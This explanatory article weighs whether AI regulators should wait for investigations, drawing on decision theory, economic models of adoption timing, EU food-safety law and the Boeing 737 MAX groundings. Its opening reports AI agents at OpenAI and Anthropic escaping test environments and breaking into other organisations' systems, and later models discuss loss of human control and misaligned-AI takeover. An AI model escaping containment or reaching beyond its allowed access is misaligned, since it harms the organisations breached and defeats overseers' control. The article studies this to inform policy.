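# Should AI policy wait for pending investigations and evaluations to conclude?

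## What does it mean for AI policy to wait for findings?

Governments and AI developers often have to decide what to do about an AI system before an investigation or evaluation of it is finished. An incident may still be unexplained, or a new model may still be going through safety tests. Some people then propose waiting for the findings, while others reply that harm may occur in the meantime. Regulators of medicines, food and aircraft have had this argument for decades. In AI it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which developers may replace before anyone has finished studying them.

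The European Commission, the EU's executive, faces such a decision in December 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials are still assessing the replies and that formal investigations may open in December or slip to January. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Both companies are still developing models in the meantime.

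The Commission is clearly waiting in one sense, since it has fined nobody and is collecting facts before it decides whether to open a case, though the companies are not waiting for the Commission. To judge that arrangement, one has to know which review is open and what is on hold until it ends.

### Who is reviewing what

A pending review is any investigation, evaluation, audit or inquiry whose findings are not yet available. Six kinds come up in AI policy, and a call to "wait for the review" can refer to any of them.

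| Review | Who runs it | Question | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | The developer, outside experts or a public safety body | What happened in this failure, and why? | Fixed in aviation, mostly open in AI |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | The developer, sometimes with an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) | What can the model do, how does it behave, and do its safeguards hold? | Usually the planned release |
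| Audit | An outside auditor | Does the developer do what its own rules or the law require? | Usually fixed by contract or a yearly cycle |
| Enforcement investigation | A regulator or prosecutor | Did the company break the law, and what should follow? | Often none |
| Legislative inquiry | A parliament or one of its committees | Should the law change? | Flexible, at the latest the end of the legislature's term |
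| Scientific assessment | A panel of researchers | What does the evidence show so far? | One for each edition, none for the subject |

The last column matters more than it may seem to. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, sets out the timetable for air accident investigations under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation: a preliminary report with factual information within 30 days, a final report within 12 months, and an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a state with a special interest, for example because its citizens were on board, may also appoint an expert who can visit the scene and see the factual information that the lead state releases. Anyone who agrees to wait for such an investigation therefore knows roughly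 what they are agreeing to. The Commission's inquiry has no comparable public timetable. Those who wait for it must wait first for the decision to open a case and then for the outcome, and the first public accounts of the summer breaches came from the two companies.

An evaluation can also end without answering its main question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies finished testing new models in 2025 and still could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. The report also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

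The third column shows another problem. An audit can find that a developer follows all of its own rules even when those rules are weak. An enforcement investigation can close because the law doesn't cover the conduct, without settling whether the conduct was dangerous. So waiting for a review makes sense only if its question bears on the decision being postponed, and often the two have little to do with each other.

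### What gets postponed, and what happens meanwhile

The delayed decisions also differ. A developer may put off releasing a model or resuming work that it paused after an incident. A developer or a government may put off restricting a model that people already use. A government may also put off passing a law or imposing a penalty.

These postponements have different effects. If a company delays a release, the model stays inside the company, whereas if a regulator delays a restriction, users keep their access to the model. Delaying a law keeps the current rules, strict or lax, in place for every model, including those not yet built. Delaying a penalty has the mildest effect. It may weaken the deterrent for other companies, but a fine still penalizes the company if it comes a year late, and the delay does not by itself expose anyone to the model.

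These cases differ in the default, meaning whether the technology stays in use or is held back until the findings arrive. Suppose a company is testing a new model and a board member says, "Let us wait for the results." The model stays unreleased, which is the cautious choice. Now suppose the company releases the model, something goes wrong, and the board member says the same about the investigation. This time, everyone keeps using the model while they wait. The board member shows the same respect for evidence both times, but the resulting policies are opposite. Calling for a wait is therefore not a position on AI risk until somebody states the default.

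Rules can set either default for what happens while a review is unfinished. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition of the assessment that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, distinguishes frameworks that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears from frameworks that require developers to show evidence of safety before release. An unfinished review blocks release under the second kind but changes nothing under the first. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 took a middle course, going ahead without the missing answer but with more precautions than usual.

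The two defaults also expose people to different mistakes. The typical risk of letting a model run is a missed danger, which is a failure to act against a danger that turns out to be real. Holding a model back risks a false alarm, or action against a danger that turns out to be small or nonexistent, which hurts people who would have benefited from the model as well as the company.

However, a default of holding models back looks cautious but may do nothing about the risks of testing. A developer can withhold a model from the public and still run it every day, and the summer breaches happened during testing.

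### Two dilemmas about timing

The choice of default matters because policymakers cannot count on evidence arriving quickly. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers must either act early on weak evidence or wait for stronger evidence while harm may occur. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared, and could even make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the term a few months later.

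The February 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but shifts the emphasis slightly. Bengio and colleagues now warn that early action can entrench ineffective interventions or even do harm. This differs from a false alarm because the danger may be real but the measure useless against it. Society then bears the burden of the measure without reducing the danger, and an entrenched rule may be hard to replace with a better one. By contrast, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of certain risks.

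The 2025 edition is itself an example, because AI advanced between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and publication in January. In those weeks, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought such a result was out of reach on one of these, a key test of abstract reasoning. The assessment had followed its normal course, and nobody had been careless. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended, and acknowledging that no information yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

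Both editions state that they synthesise evidence and do not recommend any particular policy, so a government that waits for the next edition will be better informed but will still have to decide what to do.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a related problem in 1980. He observed that early on, when society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects show only once people deploy it at scale and adjust their behaviour around it, and by then some groups have an interest in keeping it.

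The two dilemmas differ in what waiting achieves. In Collingridge's version, a government that waits learns more about a technology but gradually loses control over it. In the evidence dilemma, waiting may not even provide useful knowledge, because the findings may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. A government that lets frontier models run while it studies them can face both problems at once.

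The UCLA article argues that experience refutes only the strongest form of Collingridge's claim, that adequate control is impossible. Industrial democracies have cut pollution a great deal, though often late, and civil aviation has been extremely safe for decades. The article attributes these successes to particular conditions. Some new technologies created risks in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants from combustion. In aviation and nuclear power, the risks were hard to calculate, but they were confined to a limited number of systems run by competent operators, and engineers could build in several layers of safety. Regulators had more trouble with newly identified causes of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that last description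 well. But its development is concentrated in a small number of companies, which is closer to the aviation case and gives regulators a place to apply rules.

Collingridge also saw hope for control. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which is largely about remedies: keep several options open, design technology that performs well despite errors, and manage how deeply society comes to depend on it. Above all, he favoured decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can detect a mistake quickly and with little effort, the mistake does little harm while it lasts, and they can easily undo the damage.

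Whether a decision can be reversed is a useful test for choosing the default, because it can be applied before anyone knows whether the danger is real. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if the findings are bad, although its customers may suffer. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after release, so a review that ends a month later cannot undo the release.

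### Punishing and protecting

Waiting is appealing partly because it is the right approach to punishment. A regulator should not fine a company for breaking the law before establishing that it did. The company must be able to answer the accusation, and the regulator should delay any penalty until the facts are established, even if that takes a year. Protection, by contrast, aims to make future harm less likely, and there can be good reason to take precautions without proof that anyone is at fault.

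The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate. British law makes the same division in a provision entitled *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. Safety work can then begin from the preliminary facts, without waiting for a decision on who should pay.

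EU law on food safety goes further, allowing protective measures before the science is settled. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 March 1996 on emergency measures* (1996) banned exports of British cattle and beef because of BSE, a fatal cattle disease that people might catch from meat. The ban was an interim measure, a temporary restriction that an authority imposes before a review has ended, and the Commission acknowledged that the new information still needed detailed scientific study. Britain challenged the ban as excessive and discriminatory. The EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 1998, ruling that where a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may take protective measures before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent. The ban did not require proof that any particular farmer had done something wrong. Two years later, according to the Court's *The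 United Kingdom may prohibit imports of bovine heads* (2000), the judges accepted a British import ban that applied until an EU rule on the same materials took effect.

*Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case law of the EU's Court of First Instance, stresses that an institution must still carry out a scientific risk assessment before it can rely on precaution. The legal scholar Ferri adds that precaution has become a general principle of EU law, though some of its structure remains unclear. A protective measure also feels much like a punishment to those who bear it. British farmers lost their export markets whether or not their own herds were sick. A 1998 decision replaced the one that imposed the "temporary" ban but kept most of the ban in place, and beef exports from Great Britain could not resume until August 1999. EU courts limit such burdens through proportionality, under which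 the authority should choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. These cases establish the distinction, but they all concern food and health, so they don't settle what a regulator may do to an AI developer.

The possible EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly about punishment, which has to wait for the facts. The Commission needs to know what the models did, whether they hit any organisation in the EU, and whether the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests. Deciding how a company should isolate its next test is about protection, and only the first of those questions matters for it. A rough early account of what the models did may be enough to act on.

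## When is more information worth the delay?

A rough early account is enough if a fuller one would lead to the same decision. The general rule in decision theory is to compare how much a finding would improve the decision with how much would be lost by waiting for it.

### The rule

Someone who decides now has to pick one action to cover every possibility. Someone who waits can pick a different action for each finding. The value of information is the expected gain from that freedom:

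> value of information = E[max over a of E(u | finding)] − max over a of E(u)

In this formula, a is an action, u measures how good the outcome is, and E is an average that weights each possibility by its probability. The term to the left of the minus sign applies when the decision maker learns the finding before choosing the best action, and its outer E averages over the possible findings. The term to the right applies when the decision maker chooses without the finding. Waiting is worthwhile if the difference between the two terms exceeds the loss from the delay.

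The difference is never negative, since a decision maker can always ignore a finding. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the finding is. A regulator that would restrict a model whatever an investigation finds therefore gains nothing by delaying the restriction, even if the investigation will settle a question that has divided experts for years. It may still need the report for other decisions, such as whether to impose a fine.

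### A model awaiting release

Imagine a new model that would bring benefits worth 20 units a month for 12 months, after which a better model will replace it. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, which would cost 1,000 units if the company released it. Releasing it now is worth

> 12 × 20 − 0.10 × 1,000 = 240 − 100 = 140.

Never releasing it is worth 0, so without further information the company should release it.

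Now suppose that a two-month test would catch 80% of flaws but would also wrongly fail 10% of sound models. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Sound model (90%) | Flawed model (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 81% | 2% |
| Fails the test | 9% | 8% |

The model passes in 83% of cases, and 10 months of benefit, or 200 units, then remain. In 2% of cases it passes despite a flaw. If it fails, the company shelves it. That is the right response, because 8 out of every 17 failed models are flawed, so releasing one would risk an average cost of about 470 units for a benefit of 200. Waiting for the test is therefore worth

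> 0.83 × 200 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 166 − 20 = 146.

Waiting is better by 6 units, and the general rule gives the same answer. If the test took no time, the company could expect 0.83 × 240 − 20 = 179.2 units, so the value of information is 179.2 − 140 = 39.2. The delay loses two months of benefit if the model passes, an expected loss of 0.83 × 40 = 33.2. The difference is 39.2 − 33.2 = 6.

A small change can reverse the result. Each month of testing reduces the advantage of waiting by 16.6 units, so the advantage vanishes after 39.2 / 16.6, or about 2.4 months. It also vanishes if the test catches only half of flaws. Then 86% of all models pass, including flawed models that make up 5% of the total, and waiting is worth 0.86 × 200 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 122. The accuracy of real AI tests therefore matters as much as their length. In this example, even a perfect test would justify a wait of only a little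 over four months.

The answer also depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Suppose the company would bear only 300 of the 1,000 units of damage, and other people the rest. For the company, releasing now is worth 240 − 30 = 210. If the model failed the test, the company would still release it, because it would expect to lose only about 141 units against a benefit of 200. The test could not change the company's decision, so waiting two months would only reduce its benefit by 40 units. A regulator that counts all the damage could therefore disagree with the company about waiting, even if they agreed on every fact.

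This example depends heavily on the assumption that the 12 months start now, whether or not the company releases the model, so each month of testing loses a month of benefit. If the model would stay useful for a full year after any release date, a delay would only postpone the benefit, and the loss would be much smaller. The fixed window is probably more realistic for frontier models, because developers replace them so quickly. It may not be realistic for a hospital deciding when to adopt a diagnostic tool.

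### A system already in use

The calculation is simpler for a system that people already use, at least if one accepts some strong assumptions. Let b be the monthly benefit of the system, h the monthly harm if it is flawed, and p the probability that it is flawed. Keeping it running is worth b − ph a month. Suspending it is worth 0. The operator should therefore suspend it while

> p > b/h.

With a benefit of 20 and a possible harm of 100 a month, the threshold is 20/100, or 20%. If an incident leads investigators to put the chance of a flaw at 30%, running the system causes an expected 30 units of harm a month for 20 units of benefit, so the operator should switch it off. If a preliminary report lowers the chance to 15%, the operator should switch it back on without waiting for the final report.

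This rule doesn't depend on how long the investigation lasts, because it weighs each month separately. That works only if suspending and resuming cause no disruption. If disruption adds a one-time loss of 30 units, the length matters. At a 30% chance of a flaw, each month of suspension gains 10 units, so suspending is worthwhile only if the investigation will last more than three months.

The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the system stops, so there is no single disaster and no damage that outlasts the suspension. It assumes that users have no worse substitute to turn to, since otherwise a suspension would itself cause some harm. A unit of harm counts the same as a unit of benefit, even though different people may receive them. Finally, the rule assumes that the investigation makes the same progress whether or not the system is running. Economists who study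 AI disagree sharply about whether this last assumption is reasonable.

### Option value

Many decisions are harder to reverse than a suspension. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year showed how irreversibility affects when to decide. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument with a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns the value of each use.

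In a made-up example, developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, while preserved land will be worth either 0 or 16 with equal probability. Preserved land is worth 8 on average, so a planner who had to decide now would develop. A planner who preserves the land until its value is known can then develop if it is 0 and keep preserving if it is 16, for an average of 13. The option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open, is 13 − 10 = 3. The planner should wait unless developing now would bring in at least 3 extra units in the first period.

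In symbols, option value is again E[max] − max E, the same form as the value of information. Fisher stresses that it includes the value of the information only if the planner has held off, since a planner who has already built on the land can't use the information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Option value doesn't depend on dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about averages should take it into account.

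In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment. A firm that can build a factory now, at a cost it can never recover, may do better to wait and see whether the price of its product rises or falls. It gives up some early sales but avoids being stuck with a factory that loses money. Standard cost-benefit analysis misses this when it only compares building now with never building. Fisher shows that the factory and the land are formally the same problem. In both, the ability to postpone and the information gained by waiting are valuable only in combination.

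Irreversibility is an obvious reason to hold an AI model back, because the developer can still release it later but can't recall open weights. But irreversibility can also count against restrictions. The OECD points out in its account of cost-benefit analysis that policy costs may be as irreversible as lost benefits, for instance when firms must buy equipment that has only one use. A licensing regime for AI would have such costs. The state would have to recruit and train inspectors, companies would rebuild their procedures around the rules, and some projects would never return even if the rules did not last.

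A short calculation puts both kinds of irreversibility together. A regulator thinks that a danger is real with probability p, and an investigation will settle the matter in a year. Acting now costs K, which nobody can recover. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is unreal, but leads to irreversible harm of L if it is real. Assume that the regulator would certainly want the measure if it knew that the danger was real. Acting now then wastes K in the case of a false alarm, while waiting loses L in the case of a missed danger. The regulator should wait if

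> (1 − p) × K > p × L.

With a 30% chance of danger and a sunk cost K of 60, acting now wastes 42 units on average. Waiting is better as long as the irreversible harm the danger would cause during the year is below 140. A larger K raises that threshold, but if the harm is large enough relative to K, acting now is better even when the probability of danger is low. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct fits this inequality, because a restriction that a regulator can easily withdraw has a small K.

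### Does the prospect of learning justify more caution now?

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting to learn more about a danger is a reason for a society to be more careful in the meantime only under a fairly restrictive condition.

They consider a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic. Any damage appears in the second period and is proportional to total consumption so far, as with a pollutant that accumulates. They compare two societies that face the same risk at the start, only one of which will receive scientific findings before the second period, and ask which should consume less in the first period.

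A society that expects findings has a reason to do less now, because it can put off sacrifices and make them only if they turn out to be necessary. But it will also consume heavily after reassuring news, so it faces more future risk than a society that stays cautious throughout. People who expect a riskier future often save more today, and by the same reasoning the society should cut its consumption now.

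Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists represent well-being with a utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk, and prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. In the most common family of utility functions, relative risk aversion is a constant γ. Prudence at consumption x is then (γ + 1)/x and absolute risk aversion is γ/x, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Many economic studies use values of one or more. When γ is above one, expecting to learn is a reason to take slightly less care today.

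This result comes from comparing a society that expects to learn with one that does not. A serious enough risk warrants precautions in both. Adding irreversibility leaves the condition basically unchanged in their model, although it gives people another reason to keep their options open. In the later paper *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich conclude that irreversibility does favour precaution but that other effects leave the general prescription with "a weak economic basis". So anyone who defends an early restriction on AI by pointing to the research under way needs a further argument, for example that the harm would be permanent.

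### Economic models of AI timing

Several economists have applied these ideas to AI since 2023. They reach different advice mostly because they make different assumptions about how society learns.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may be of a disastrous kind, and if so its harmful uses will come to light at some unknown date. Some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Their rule for when a sector should adopt is, in simplified form,

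> gain now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would become apparent, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model, because if every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero and no sector would have any reason to hold off.

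As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that a new technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The chance falls to about 13% after a decade without one and 8% after two. They also assume that half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the technology and that damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly, speed up later and take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, adoption should take almost 60 years.

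Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for their surprising conclusion that a more productive technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that damages grow along with the technology's capabilities. Second, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. The conclusion reverses in sectors where the damage would be small compared with output. They also find that private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, like the company that would have released its model even after a failed test.

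In their model, society learns at the same speed whether it uses the technology everywhere or nowhere. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they acknowledge that early use might also teach something. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called the assumption "independent learning" and noted that Arrow and Fisher had also relied on it.

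Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and asks what happens if society can discover a harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and the more widely people use a harmful technology in the first, the more likely they are to discover the harm. His results depend on whether adoption is reversible and on whether the planner is an optimist, who would adopt the technology on current evidence, or a pessimist, who would not. The table shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption.

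| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

In the suspension example, with a benefit of 20 and a possible harm of 100 a month, the simple rule was to suspend the system if the chance of a flaw, p, exceeded 0.2. Suppose that only use can reveal the flaw and that one month of full use is sure to do so. Running the system for that month is worth 20 − 100p. If no flaw appears, the operator gains another 20 the following month, which adds 20 × (1 − p). The total is positive as long as p is below one third. If the system would stay useful for another eleven months instead of one, the threshold would rise to 0.75. The operator would then keep running the system for the first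 month even if it was probably harmful, because the expected benefit of the later months would outweigh the expected net harm in the first.

The case for Gans's view is strongest for harms that depend on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper for general readers, gives the examples of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests can't show what happens to schools once every pupil has a capable AI model. The case is weaker for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, which a developer can study in a test environment, and it fails for a harm too large to survive even once. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and set catastrophic risk aside as a worry about a different kind of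 AI, a distinction that was easier to make in January 2024 than it is now. He doesn't recommend unlimited use, and *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), his article for a business magazine, favours small-scale experiments over a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Both sides are probably right about some harms, so a regulator would like a policy that works under either assumption. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may bear too little of the harm or capture too much of the gain. The policy with the best worst-case result is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in.

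To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap stops the firm from going faster for selfish reasons. If the firm chooses to go more slowly, perhaps because it has private reasons for concern, society does at least as well as under the regulator's own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the cap is one the regulator will still want to follow later. A firm that expects the regulator to keep to its policy has less reason to test the regulator's resolve. The regulator still needs to know roughly how fast evidence will arrive, and it must be able to measure and limit the scale of the technology.

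In all of these models, waiting is valuable because people learn whether a danger exists. Time can also reduce the danger, if researchers use it to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this second benefit over the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. A lab divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

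Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now, and adds up the hazard over time. A month's pause is then worth

> m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, A is the hazard that still lies ahead, and w is the hazard from keeping the current model in operation during the pause. In his main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.386. A month's pause at the very start saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The saving shrinks as models become more dangerous to operate, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero, and the pause merely prolongs people's exposure to the current model.

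This formula assumes that the lab resumes where it left off, at the same pace. In practice, its computing power would keep growing during the pause, so it could go faster afterwards. Gan finds that an early 12-month pause could then lower the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learned anything, because the lab would spend less time operating each of the more dangerous models. Others worry that this rapid catch-up would itself be dangerous. Who is right depends on whether the risk of each advance rises more than in proportion to its speed, which is also unknown.

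Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, the time a rival might need to catch up. In the scenario, the final model's hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Only 30 months are available, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed in the scenario. Gan constructs a policy in which the lab spends a year on safety alone and then repeats its original path with its larger supply of computing power. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it reduces the risk of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five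 years.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Gan took the scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and describes the magnitudes as judgments, not estimates. He also assumes that labs obey the rules and that the rival's lag is fixed.

### The missing inputs

Gan states that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Nobody knows how much of today's safety knowledge would still protect people from much stronger models either, and the advice on when to pause depends on that share. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period but half of early knowledge stops being useful, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month nine.

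Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameters in their model. They set the chance of a disaster at 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Gan lists other figures: 75% from the AI Futures Project for development at full speed, 25% from the group Samotsvety Forecasting for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These refer to different events and periods, so nobody can simply average them. The share of adoption that society could reverse is equally uncertain, and no model can provide a general estimate of how much of the relevant learning requires real use.

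But a decision maker does not always need an exact probability. In the example of the model awaiting release, the two-month test is the best choice if the chance of a flaw is between about 9% and 53%. Below that range the company should release the model at once, and above it the company should shelve the model without testing. Board members whose estimates range from 15% to 40% can therefore agree to wait. If the test catches only half of flaws, the range shrinks to between 14% and 31%, and members with estimates above 31% would favor shelving the model instead.

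## What happened when authorities waited too long?

In December 2018, while the investigation into a Boeing 737 MAX crash was still open, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated how many more of the aircraft would probably crash if Boeing did not change the design. This was the kind of rough estimate needed to decide whether to act before an investigation ends. The FAA let the fleet keep flying, and a second aircraft crashed three months later. Regulators also waited to act on Tesla's Autopilot, BSE and asbestos, for between a few years and a century.

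### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, flight software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates the aircraft is pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty on the Lion Air flight. Few pilots had heard of the system, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's approval. The fullest account of what the FAA knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

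As an interim measure, the FAA first issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling crews to treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a procedure. The draft had named MCAS, but the agency removed the name. It later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused crews in an emergency.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that, even with the directive in force, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people, unless Boeing changed MCAS. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. They expected a fix by July 2019. When the committee published the estimate a year later, the FAA replied that it had used the analysis to validate its directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

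That defence looks better in light of the risk the estimate implied during the wait itself. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 300 to 500 aircraft would be flying in the seven months before July, so the estimate implied a 2 to 3% chance of another crash in that time. That is high for an airliner, but an official who trusted the figure might have thought a worldwide grounding disproportionate.

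The estimate of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years after the directive deserved more suspicion. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, airlines had about 240 MAXs and had been flying the type for 17 months, or perhaps 170 aircraft-years in all. If the estimate was right, either Lion Air had been extraordinarily unlucky or a reminder to pilots had made the aircraft more than 50 times safer. One crash is too small a sample to establish the real rate, but it was a reason to re-examine the assumption about how pilots would respond. There was already evidence against that assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects a reaction within four seconds. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared the test with the FAA.

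Several reviews were pending that winter. Indonesian investigators did not publish their final report on the crash until October 2019. An FAA office in Seattle was checking whether Boeing had followed the rules when it certified MCAS, and by 8 February 2019 it had a draft that found no violations. Even a finished version would not have helped anyone decide whether to let the aircraft fly, because its compliance with the rules had little to do with its safety. Boeing was also redesigning the software, and in November 2018 one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

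Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended waiting, arguing that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019, he and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two committee chairs as a "one-off". When committee staff later said to him that the agency had decided the design changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did." Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, at first told the committee that the agency hadn't known the root cause. But his written answers acknowledged that the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and about MCAS, and that it had already settled on a design change as the permanent remedy when it issued the directive. A full account of the cause took another year, but the agency knew enough to choose the remedy within about a week. While the agency waited for that remedy, Boeing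 delivered nearly 150 more aircraft.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and India did the same. The EU's aviation agency called its order precautionary and said one reason for it was that the agency had no direct access to the investigation. The FAA treated a similar lack of data as a reason not to act. On 11 March it told other regulators that it had no data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions", and on the evening of the 12th it still saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the MAX on the 13th, and the United States did so later that day.

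The Transportation Department's inspector general later examined those three days. NBC San Diego reports that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the aircraft, and that one of them had preliminarily estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Nobody finished or reviewed that estimate, because the detailed flight data had not arrived. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* quotes the inspector general's findings that the first raw data were hard to compare with Lion Air's, and that early information about the aircraft's configuration pointed away from MCAS. Then on 13 March Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flight paths matched, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami went straight to the acting administrator and told him to ground the fleet.

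The deadly delay came before the second crash, and no one died because of the three-day delay after it. The FAA had understood the mechanism of the first crash since November, but in March it was waiting for proof that the second crash resembled it. The inspector general found that the agency had broadly followed its own procedures, though HSToday lists seven recommendations, starting with documenting how the agency makes urgent decisions such as a grounding.

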